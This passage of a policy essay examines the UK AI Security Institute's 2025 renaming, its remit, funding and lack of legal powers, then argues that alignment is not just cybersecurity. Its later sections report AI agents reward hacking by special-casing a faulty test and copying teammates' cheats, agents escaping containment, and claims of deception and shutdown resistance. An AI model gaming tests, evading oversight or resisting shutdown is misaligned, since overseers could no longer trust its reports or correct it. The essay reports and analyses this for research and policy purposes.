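| Press release, 14 February | AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" | No mention | AISI's work "won't change" |
| Munich speech, 14 February | AISI's staff are "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" | Losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" | The name matches "what most people would expect" |
| Letter to Onwurah, 24 February | AISI "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech" | Risks may come "from the models themselves" | The name "better reflects the Institute's focus" |
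| Statement to Parliament, 24 February | AISI's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech" or on deciding what counts as bias | Risks may come "from the models themselves" | AISI keeps "the priorities they have always focussed on" |

Loss of control remained part of AISI's work. Kyle told the conference that AISI's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced systems "must be avoided at all costs". In the letter and the statement, he repeated the speech's warning about risks from the models themselves almost word for word, but left out the sentence in which he had called a loss of control catastrophic.

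The press release did not address this point, which led Meyer (2025) to conclude in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that AISI no longer seemed to be concerned with AI "running amok". The article appeared in Fortune just after midnight in London on 14 February. Its conclusion was a fair reading of the press release, whose examples were weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, but the speech later that day showed it to be wrong.

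Bias is a harder case because the government gave three accounts of it. "Will not focus" refers to the future and could mean that AISI was giving up work on bias, while "doesn't centre on" describes work already under way. A spokesperson for Kyle's department went further, telling UKTN that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute" (*AI Safety Institute rebrand is a 'downgrade' of ethics standards*, 2025).

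The founding document contradicts the spokesperson on bias. It lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination under "Evaluation priorities", and suggests that AISI might develop techniques for finding bias in training data. Meyer also noted that AISI had invited applications for research grants on societal risks.

The spokesperson's account is more plausible as a description of where most of the effort had gone. Hogarth, still AISI's chair, said in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". An outside critic, Ayesha Bhatti, agreed that AISI had always concentrated on extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyber threats, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, a statement for the think tank Center for Data Innovation. The assurance that the work "won't change" was therefore probably close to the truth for most of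 AISI's staff. It was misleading about the remit, because the government had removed a subject that it had promised 15 months earlier to study.

Kyle told Onwurah in the letter that work on bias would continue outside AISI. His department was supporting research on discrimination through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and its work on AI assurance was meant to ensure that the whole economy adopted AI responsibly. But bias was only one of the societal impacts on the original list. Kyle did not say whether AISI would still study privacy harms, psychological effects or manipulation, or who would do so if it stopped.

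Freedom of speech was not among the four areas, so Kyle was ruling out something AISI had never listed as a priority. The most likely explanation is American politics. Ritchie and colleagues quote Kara Frederick, a conservative technology specialist who later joined the White House, calling the term "AI safety" "radioactive in some very conservative circles". They suggest that the British government may have wanted its messages to match those of its American allies, even though AISI's fundamental objectives had not changed. The timing fits, and Washington renamed its own institute later in 2025, but neither fact proves Kyle's motive.

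He gave a principled reason for leaving bias out. AISI's staff were scientists, he said, "not politicians – nor should they be", so they should not decide what counts as discrimination. Any measure of bias does depend on contested judgments about fairness, but somebody also has to judge how much risk of a biological attack is acceptable. AISI could study that risk because its founders had left such decisions to others. It could likewise have measured how a model treats different groups and let ministers decide what was unfair.

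### Objections to the new remit

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute whose work AISI had planned to build on in its studies of societal impacts, objected to AISI dropping bias from its work. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director there, told The Independent that the government was failing to address a range of harms it had promised to tackle through AISI. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology.

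This is Kyle's economic argument applied to a different harm. If people need to trust AI before they will use it, a system that wrongly flags them for fraud may put them off as much as one that a criminal can misuse. Kyle would presumably reply that another part of his department was dealing with bias. That answers the charge of neglect only if the other programmes can examine the most advanced models as closely as AISI can.

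Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, was more concerned about transparency. He said that if the government stopped examining the data used to train AI models, it risked leaving decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms. He called security and transparency "mutually reinforcing". Kyle's plan to keep some test results among allies shows how they can also conflict. Publishing the details of a model's dangerous abilities might help people who want to use them, but outsiders cannot check unpublished results.

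The AI Now Institute, a US research group that studies the social effects of AI, objected to the turn towards defence. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was preparing to use advanced models in its armed forces. She argued that such models could themselves endanger national security, because they have cyber vulnerabilities and adversaries can extract sensitive training data from them. She feared that the models would be declared fit for use too early, after superficial checks "under the banner of security".

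The press release supports only part of this. It assigns the defence laboratory to assess risks and does not mention military use. Khlaaf also said that evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships", which was a more immediate concern. She did not mention Anthropic, but the government had just agreed to explore using its products in public services while AISI continued to study their risks. A department that hopes to benefit from Anthropic's technology has a reason to welcome good test results.

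However, AISI could not keep its distance from AI companies. It relied on them to volunteer their models for testing, and it still has no legal power to compel them, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The insulation Khlaaf wanted would have required a law giving AISI access to models whether or not their developers liked its conclusions.

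The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, was content with the new name. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), it told American policymakers that they could copy the name if they liked, and that arguing over terminology was a waste of time. But it worried that AISI would now study only harms with a clear perpetrator, which it compared to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane "and only worrying about who the pilot is". It wrote that AI systems had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down, and that a malfunction in a power grid or a financial market could be devastating even if nobody was at fault.

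Kyle said in his speech that AISI would continue to study loss of control, which answers part of this criticism. But AISI's new team and its partners within government all dealt with crime, defence or national security, and none was specifically for AI that escapes its operators' control. The group was therefore right to worry about emphasis, but it overstated the change in scope. Ordinary malfunctions are a separate, older gap. For example, none of the four areas in the 2023 document clearly covered a model that misreads a sensor in a water plant, which is neither misuse nor loss of control.

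Bhatti made the opposite complaint, that the government had changed too little. She wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI. She thought the new name only drew attention to AISI's limited relevance at a time when countries such as China, France and the United States were focusing more on speeding up AI adoption.

Two weeks after the announcement, security specialists explained in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* why its effect was hard to predict. They agreed that AI security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacking and poisoned data, but they disagreed about what safety means. Some took it to mean reliability, such as a self-driving car stopping at a red light, while others included deepfakes and biased decisions. The risk in treating safety as security therefore depended on which of these the governments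 counted as safety.

Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, feared that people would see AI safety as a form of censorship, though it also includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models. He warned against sorting problems too neatly into bias and harmful content. But he doubted the new names would change regulation much, since he considered everything done so far "largely ineffective anyway". Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that organizes searches for security flaws, noted that some British safety work, such as preventing AI-generated images of child abuse, appeared to be continuing.

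### The claim that the government made

Kyle did not claim that AI safety is a branch of cybersecurity. He described AISI's subject as "serious AI risks with security implications", which suggests that other AI risks have none, and he left bias to other programmes without denying that it was a problem. He used "security" to mean national security and protection from crime, with cyberattacks as one threat among several. A terrorist who makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help, for example, may do so without exposing, altering or blocking access to any computer record. By the definition that Axios's experts shared, much of AISI's work was not AI security.

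This wider sense explains how loss of control could stay within a security institute's remit. If security means protecting the country, the danger can come from a hostile state or from the AI itself. "A security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from," Kyle told the conference. He was talking about the countries that models come from, but the same reasoning covers models that act against their operators. The drawback of defining security this broadly is that it no longer requires an adversary.

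The renaming shows little sign of the method claim either. AISI would use the NCSC's expertise to study how attackers might exploit AI, and already tested safeguards by trying to break them. But Kyle did not propose using cybersecurity's methods to study deception or loss of control, or holding AI developers to cybersecurity standards.

Kyle put a mild form of the institutional claim into practice by having a body with a security remit lead the government's research on the most serious AI risks. Handing AISI to the NCSC or the Ministry of Defence would have gone much further, but it stayed in the science department under the same chair. The UK government's online record lists the old institute as closed because it had "changed name". *Not All Anquan Is the Same* cites the episode as evidence that "safety" and "security" are not interchangeable in English-language policy. The choice of word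 clearly mattered to ministers and critics, but Kyle also insisted that the work was the same under both names.

Kyle adopted the institutional claim without arguing for it. Saying that a name describes the existing work honestly, or meets public expectations, only defends the label. The argument about trust and growth is a reason to reduce AI's risks, whichever body does the work. Ministers had made a better case in 2023, when they pointed out that some tests require secret knowledge. That is a strong reason to involve security agencies in research on weapons and cyberattacks. It is a much weaker reason to involve them in research on models that deceive their operators, because detecting and correcting deception relies largely on machine learning skills. To support a security remit for this problem, Kyle would have had to show that it would produce better research than the broader remit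 it replaced, and he did not try to.

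## What government institutes gained and lost under the security name, 2025–2026

AISI's record since February 2025 only partly shows whether the security remit helped it. The institute now has roughly three times the technical staff it had in May 2024, written agreements with leading developers and the attention of the prime minister. It still has no legal powers. AI models also became far better at breaking into computer systems over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much the new name contributed to these gains.

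### AISI's record under its two names

| Measure | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | £100 million for the original taskforce (2023) | £120 million in a Budget package (October 2026) |
| Technical staff | Over 30 (May 2024) | Over 100 (2026) |
| Unreleased models | Tested versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (2024) | Tested Claude Mythos and Fable; lost access to new models for 17 days (2026) |
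| Agreements with developers | Promises at the 2023 summit | Written agreements with Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Legal powers | None, but ministers had promised a law | None |

The sums in the first row do not show how AISI's annual spending changed. The £100 million was start-up money for the taskforce that became AISI, and the £120 million was one item in a package that Ingham (2026) described shortly before the Budget in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*. The division of that package is a better guide to the government's priorities. Biosecurity received £165 million, and AI cyber defence received £130 million, according to Stan (2026) in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*. Each received more than AISI, which tests the models and got less than a fifth of the package.

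Several larger totals are easy to mistake for AISI's budget. The £500 million that the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) counted more than £700 million, including support for British technology firms. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promoted the package as both help for those firms and protection from threats, the same pairing of growth and security that Kyle had used in Munich.

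The staff figures are clearer evidence of growth. The government said AISI had over 30 technical staff in May 2024, when it announced the institute's San Francisco office, and AISI now reports more than 100 on its website. However, the first nine months of that period came before the renaming. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting top technical people although it pays less than private companies. These recruits may care more about early access to the best models than about the institute's name.

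AISI had early access to models under its old name too. In late 2024 it worked with its US counterpart to test versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Even then, it could not rely on every developer to submit models. Before the 2024 general election, a Commons committee chaired by Greg Clark urged the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models for testing, according to Professional Security's *MPs on AI*.

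In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" to examine Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. Three months later, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, which still calls the body the AI Safety Institute, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI.

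Treating AI as a matter of national security may make such interruptions more common. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes three groups that want access to models: governments, independent evaluators of safety and security, and cybersecurity specialists who use the models for defence. It argues that a US executive order reinforced the state's claim to see a model before anyone else. Once a government regards a model as a strategic asset, even its allies may have to wait. But AISI's name probably had little to do with the White House's request, because the US would have had the same reason to go first if AISI had still been a safety institute.

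AISI's legal position did not improve. The campaign group ControlAI points out that, a month before the renaming, the government promised in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan to turn AISI from an advisory body into a statutory one. In March 2025 Feryal Clark, a technology minister, told Parliament that the government still intended to legislate on the most powerful systems and would consult the public. When an MP asked that July whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point where people use them. Baroness Lloyd gave much the same answer in October when asked about binding regulatory functions.

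Much of AISI's published research under the new name concerns attacks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed about half of a set of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from less than 10% in earlier tests, according to Computer Weekly. AISI's testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested, but it took them longer. Over several generations of models, the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of forbidden request, had risen from minutes to several hours. A later AISI study compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

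A government can learn from such findings how long it has before criminals can run models with a dangerous ability on their own computers. But AISI released its most widely used product, the free model-testing software Inspect, in May 2024, before it took its present name. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes now use Inspect.

### What happened to alignment research

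The Center for AI Policy had feared that AISI would study only harms with a clear perpetrator. Five months after the renaming, AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. It began with £15 million from a coalition that included the British and Canadian governments, charities, Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic, and offered grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen its first 60 projects across eight countries.

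The fund draws only partly on security methods. In its research agenda, it invites ideas from cryptography, but also from game theory, learning theory, cognitive science and computational complexity theory. A security institute can therefore pay for alignment research without treating alignment as a branch of cybersecurity.

The sum is still small, about a fifth of what the 2026 Budget package gave to AI cyber defence. Some of it comes from companies whose models AISI tests, which adds to Khlaaf's worry that evaluators are too close to the industry. Grants to outside academics are a smaller problem than payments to the testers would be, but AISI now has one more reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI and Anthropic. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to concentrate on work that only it can do and advise against making it a research funder, but the Alignment Project has already made it one.

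AISI's stated mission also includes alignment. Its website lists "safeguards, alignment, and control" among the solutions it works on. Control here means measures that would prevent serious harm even if a model's aims were bad.

The clearest sign that AISI was still concerned with more than attackers was a four-page letter dated 29 November 2026. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They stressed that they were highly uncertain, but believed AI's abilities could grow faster than people's capacity to oversee and control them. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable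 evidence shows these will be adequate for much more capable systems.

None of those passages depends on an attacker. Burnham had the letter published on the day he appeared before a parliamentary committee, where he called for an international agreement on AI. The first of his four principles was that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Only the fourth mentioned bad actors. He called the proposed agreement a compact "on AI safety" and asked the AI Security Institute to publish details of new international standards for discussion.

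### Persuasion stayed and bias went

AISI's staff kept studying manipulation after Kyle dropped bias from their remit. In December 2025 *Science* published an AISI study of how conversational AI changes people's political opinions. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part, and the researchers tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it to pack its answers with facts and evidence, increased its persuasiveness more than tailoring its messages to the individual did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

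A model can mislead people in this way without a malicious user, but a hostile government could exploit such a model, so a security institute can easily justify the research. Research on bias is harder to justify on security grounds, because a biased system usually harms people without helping any enemy. In her October 2025 answer, Baroness Lloyd gave cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems as examples of AISI's work, and did not mention bias.

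Kyle had told MPs that other programmes would deal with discrimination. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) suggests that those programmes were not enough. It treats discrimination and threats to privacy as key risks and identifies gaps in existing legal protection. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the committee wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain.

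Keeping bias in AISI's remit would not have filled these gaps, since AISI could neither enforce equality law nor compensate anyone. The country's narrower loss was one of the few public bodies that could have examined the most advanced models for bias before release, when a developer can still correct them fairly easily.

### The American and international renamings

The US government made a similar change on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he told the center to concentrate on demonstrable risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems. He also told it to defend American companies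 against burdensome rules abroad.

A strict reading of "demonstrable" in the American remit would exclude a risk until a model had displayed it. Researchers can show today that a model helps with a cyberattack by giving it the task, but they cannot demonstrate in the same way that a much more capable future model will escape control, which is the kind of risk AISI's directors described to Burnham.

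In practice, CAISI has interpreted its remit more broadly. Its January 2026 request for evidence on AI agents covered models that pursue misaligned objectives without having been compromised. In late 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when its testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The same evaluation measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. A government may reasonably want to know this, but measuring it requires officials to judge political speech, which both Kyle and Lutnick had presented as a reason for moving away from the old approach.

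The international network of institutes also changed its name in December 2025. Governments had agreed in May 2024 to set it up as a network of AI safety institutes. They renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security". Usage still varies, and Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) refers to the members as AI Security Institutes.

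Only Britain put "security" in its new name, while the United States chose "standards and innovation" and the network chose "measurement". One would expect more of them to use the word if governments had become convinced that AI safety is a security problem. The pattern fits better with a shared wish to drop the word "safety", which had become awkward in Washington. The renamings are therefore weak evidence for the institutional claim and no evidence for the subset claim, although security work did gain importance in both countries.

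### Did the name cause the gains?

AISI might have prospered after February 2025 whatever ministers called it, because it had strong political support from the start. Ritchie and colleagues trace British concern about catastrophic risks from AI back to about 2012, when DeepMind's progress began to attract attention. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a meeting in 2023 between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even them. AISI had direct access to the prime minister before it was renamed, which few research bodies have. By 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also an AI adviser to Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer.

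The other rival explanation is the rise in AI's hacking ability. In April 2026, 14 months after the renaming, AISI found in an evaluation that Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said that many countries then became extremely interested in learning from AISI. The October Budget and Burnham's public use of AISI's letter came later. Burnham told MPs that November had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined. A government facing those attacks would probably have turned to AISI under either name.

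One could separate these explanations by comparing AISI with bodies that were still called safety institutes in 2025, such as Canada's and Japan's. For staff, budget or early access, the estimated effect of the name would be:

*Effect* = (AISI's change) − (average change at the other institutes)

The period from February 2025 to March 2026 would be the most informative, since it falls after the renaming but before the Mythos evaluation. If AISI's staff grew by 60% in those months and the other institutes' by 50%, the name could explain at most the difference of 10 percentage points, and British politics might explain that too. If AI models' hacking ability was the main cause of growth, all the institutes that test for it should have grown faster from April 2026, whatever their names.

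Even this comparison would not be conclusive, because a government that is keen on security may both rename its institute and give it more money. Its interest in security would then explain both the name and the gains. Comparing teams within AISI would avoid part of this problem. Its alignment and cyber teams share the institute's name and answer to the same ministers, so if the cyber team grew much faster after April 2026, the most likely reason would be the change in what models could do.

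The known dates suggest that hacking ability explains the gains better than the name does, since the foreign interest and the Budget money came after Mythos. Staff growth began too early to be evidence for either. But the name may have prevented losses, which a comparison of gains could miss. In early 2025, Washington might have treated an institute with "safety" in its title as part of a discredited programme, and AISI needed American companies to cooperate. The new name may have kept those relationships intact, but the 17 days without new models show that any such protection was limited.

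### What a vague word was good for

The renaming may also have given up a term that helped different communities work together, a loss that staff numbers don't measure. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, argued that "AI safety" is a boundary object, a term that lets communities cooperate without agreeing on its exact meaning. The White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights used safety to cover discrimination, among other harms. A California bill of 2024 used it mainly to mean preventing mass casualties and enormous financial damage, so a model could be safe in one sense and not the other. Even so, President Biden's executive order on AI put civil rights, lost jobs and biological weapons under the same heading.

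Wang's best example comes from the 2023 summit at which Sunak launched AISI. US Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes faces an "existential" threat too. The summit was mostly about threats to humanity as a whole, and Harris could challenge that emphasis because nobody had defined whose safety was at stake. That challenge is harder to make at a security institute whose founding announcement rules out a focus on bias.

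But "security" is also a vague word, and under that name AISI gained partners such as the Home Office, the defence laboratory and the NCSC. In October 2026 AISI and the NCSC were among the bodies that issued the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). AISI lost some potential allies in civil rights and gained others in policing and defence. Wang would not have welcomed this change, having warned that talk of an AI cold war serves particular commercial and political interests and closes down debate.

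A shared term can also hide a disagreement until someone has to write a law. In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. Parliament kept the older term. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, records that the government had interpreted the term as preventing harm from AI "whether accidental or deliberate", which covers all four of the database deletions a company might suffer.

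### A tester without powers

By autumn 2026, the argument about AISI had moved from its name to its powers. In May, MPs had questioned the reliance on voluntary commitments, and a minister had replied that regulations applied to AI at the point of use and that a new law allowed the government to bring unregulated chatbots under its rules. In September, the chair of the Commons science committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after an OpenAI system had been involved in a security incident at another company. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether AISI was still fit for purpose.

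ControlAI wants to make AISI an independent regulator with the power to enforce safety standards on the most advanced models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* opposes making it a regulator. The case for keeping the roles apart is that developers may be franker with scientists who cannot punish them. That benefit depends on developers continuing to cooperate, and the events of September showed that they might stop if another government asked them to.

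The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry on 13 October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned four leading AI companies, followed by AISI and senior officials, according to its announcement. In a letter that September, the committee had complained that AISI took almost two months to answer a request for a meeting, then offered a date when MPs would be away. AISI's informal structure lets it work quickly but also gives Parliament little control over it.

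The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praised AISI's research but identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no legal right to examine models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a dangerous release. The report treats access to models and the power to stop their release as separate matters, which suggests a compromise between ControlAI and the Tony Blair Institute. Parliament could give AISI a right to test models and leave enforcement to another body, so AISI's scientists would not have to decide penalties.

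A right of access would also have limits. As the committee noted, companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then delay its release there or use the model only internally.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI reduce its dependence on early access. They want it to help British AI testing and certification companies become trusted suppliers, and to study how to verify what AI developers and agents have done. They think other countries might accept AISI as an honest broker because neither AI superpower controls it. But supporting the testing industry would take AISI beyond its remit as a security research body, so ministers would have to widen its mandate less than two years after Kyle narrowed it.

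The committee also observed that companies are not obliged to act when AISI's assessment of a model differs from their own. AISI's directors could tell the prime minister that existing safety techniques might not be adequate for much stronger systems, but they could not require any developer to wait for better techniques.

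## Alignment problems that involve no attacker

Security mechanisms enforce a policy, whereas people who work on alignment must also ask what the policy should be, whose values it serves and whether the system has learned it. A model that nobody can steal, trick or tamper with may still have a bad objective, which would make it secure but unsafe. This possibility is the main objection to the claim that AI safety is a branch of cybersecurity.

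A perfect security mechanism guarantees that a system does only what its policy permits. Safety requires that the system do no serious harm. The mechanism therefore guarantees safety only if the policy forbids every seriously harmful action.

A policy that permits nothing meets this condition but makes the system useless. A useful policy permits many actions, and some of them will be harmful in circumstances its writers did not foresee. Security engineers help their clients write policies, but they usually let the system's owner decide what deserves protection, and the owner's wishes may be the source of the harm.

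### A badly specified objective

Suppose a clinic has one doctor and ten patients in the waiting room. Nine need ten minutes each, and one, who is seriously ill, needs an hour. The clinic tells an AI scheduling system to minimize the average wait. If the ill patient goes first, the others wait between 60 and 140 minutes, and the average over all ten is 90 minutes. If the ill patient goes last, the average falls to 45 minutes, so the system schedules the sickest person last, with a wait of an hour and a half.

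The patients' records are still confidential, correct and available, and the system had the authority to set the order, so there has been no security breach.

The clinic could correct the objective by counting each minute of the ill patient's wait as *w* minutes. Seeing that patient first gives 900 weighted minutes, and seeing them last gives 360 + 90*w*, so the ill patient should go first if *w* is more than 6. Security engineers can stop an intruder from changing *w*, but their methods cannot determine whether it should be 5 or 7. That depends on how much one person's suffering matters relative to other people's time, and the patients may disagree about that.

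According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), AI ethics researchers ask whose values and interests an objective represents, while safety researchers more often look for a mistake in the objective or a way to control the system. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities. They sorted papers partly by keywords, so some of the divide may be a difference in vocabulary. Making AI safety a branch of cybersecurity would probably widen the divide, because security specialists have little practice in deciding between people's competing interests.

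### A goal learned wrongly in training

A system may fail to learn an objective that its designers specified correctly. Suppose engineers train an agent to delete old test copies of databases and reward it only when it deletes the right one. In every training example, the old copy is also the smaller of two databases. The rules "delete the old copy" and "delete the smaller database" earn the same reward, so the agent may learn either. If it learns the rule about size, it will delete a company's live records the first time they take up less space than the test copy.

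Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. It differs from specification gaming because the engineers never rewarded a wrong deletion. Nobody poisoned the training data either. Ordinary testing can easily miss the fault if few companies have a live database smaller than their test copy.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave another hypothetical example in a September 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). An AI never steals during tests, but only because stealing there would mean breaking a lock, which it is averse to doing. It has no such aversion to electronic locks, so it steals once it encounters one. Security staff could keep it away from electronic locks if they guessed that these mattered. To find out why it had behaved well until then, they would have to study what it had learned.

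### Reward hacking among Vaid's agents

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied it in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. The agents ran on six commercial models, most on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests that it could read and run. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade the agents to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to write "ABORT" with an explanation if they could not complete the task. An agent could be honest by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault. It could also cheat, for example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer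 for only that input.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. In a further experiment, Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone but read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not read it.

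Cheating became much more common once agents could see somebody else do it:

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | 4% with only honest work in the record |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% | 96% without the note |
| A new problem and an empty record, after an accepted cheat on an earlier problem | 70% | 32% if the earlier record was also empty |
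| Code from six neighbours in a network of 256, at least one of them cheating | 44% | 2% with no cheating neighbour |

In the networks, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and labelled no code as accepted. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The difference between 44% and 2% may overstate the neighbours' influence, because honest agents in some networks posted warnings, and these would have reduced both the number of cheating neighbours and the agents' own cheating.

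No outsider was involved. The agents submitted code with tools they had permission to use, so the access controls worked as intended. The agents violated a policy in the sense that they broke an explicit rule, but the automatic check meant to enforce good work rewarded the violation because its specification was wrong.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too, although the record almost always marked it as rejected. A security team would normally quarantine a malicious file, and Vaid suggests testing the equivalent by removing rejected cheats from the record. Security practice might therefore limit the spread of a problem that no attacker started.

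Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat the word "accepted" as permission, or they may simply learn from the record a method that works when every honest solution fails. Changing only the label made a large difference, which supports the first explanation. But most agents also copied a cheat automatically labeled as rejected, so permission cannot fully explain the copying.

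The timing of warnings also mattered. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% cheated if the record had already accepted it. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, so that warnings can arrive before a cheat is accepted.

These rates depend heavily on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated when Vaid ran networks on a second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Still, agents have cheated outside such experiments. In September 2026, Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that agents from leading companies had escaped containment to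 cheat on assigned tasks.

### Harm that builds up without a breach

A listener at Carlsmith's talk warned that people may hand more and more of their thinking to AI because it saves effort at the time, and gradually lose abilities they would have wanted to keep. This could happen even if the AI wrote each email exactly as its user asked. Carlsmith replied that he would not call this disempowerment until the AI refused to give the task back. That limit is sensible for a talk about AI seizing power, but a person who gets the task back after ten years may no longer be able to do it.

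The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found some early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and make people trust AI output without enough scrutiny. It found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing.

Suppose every publisher in a country stops hiring junior writers because AI drafts are cheaper. No publisher breaks any rule. Fifteen years later the country has few experienced editors, because hardly anyone had the chance to become one. A security team would have had no incident to respond to.

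The drafting software did what its users intended, so it was aligned in the narrow sense. It was misaligned only if alignment means doing what is good for people. Under either definition, the case is a counterexample to the claim that AI safety is a branch of cybersecurity, provided that AI safety includes gradual harm, as it does for Bengio and colleagues.

### What work on aims adds to restrictions

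In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the 2025 essay behind his talk, Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's motivations, the criteria by which it chooses, from its options, which are what it can do. He compares an AI to an office worker who could embezzle money. The employer relies partly on the worker's honesty and partly on security measures and the law, which make theft harder and less attractive.

Restrictions on an AI become less effective as it becomes more capable, because it can find ways around more of them. An AI that was good enough at hacking might be dangerous to run behind most current cybersecurity. People would then depend on the AI to reject the harmful options they had failed to block.

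Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test an AI only where it has no chance of causing a catastrophe. They need its good behaviour to carry over to situations where it does have that chance, and if it takes over, they cannot retrain it and try again. He divides the work into four steps:

1. Make sure that the AI follows instructions wherever developers can safely test it.
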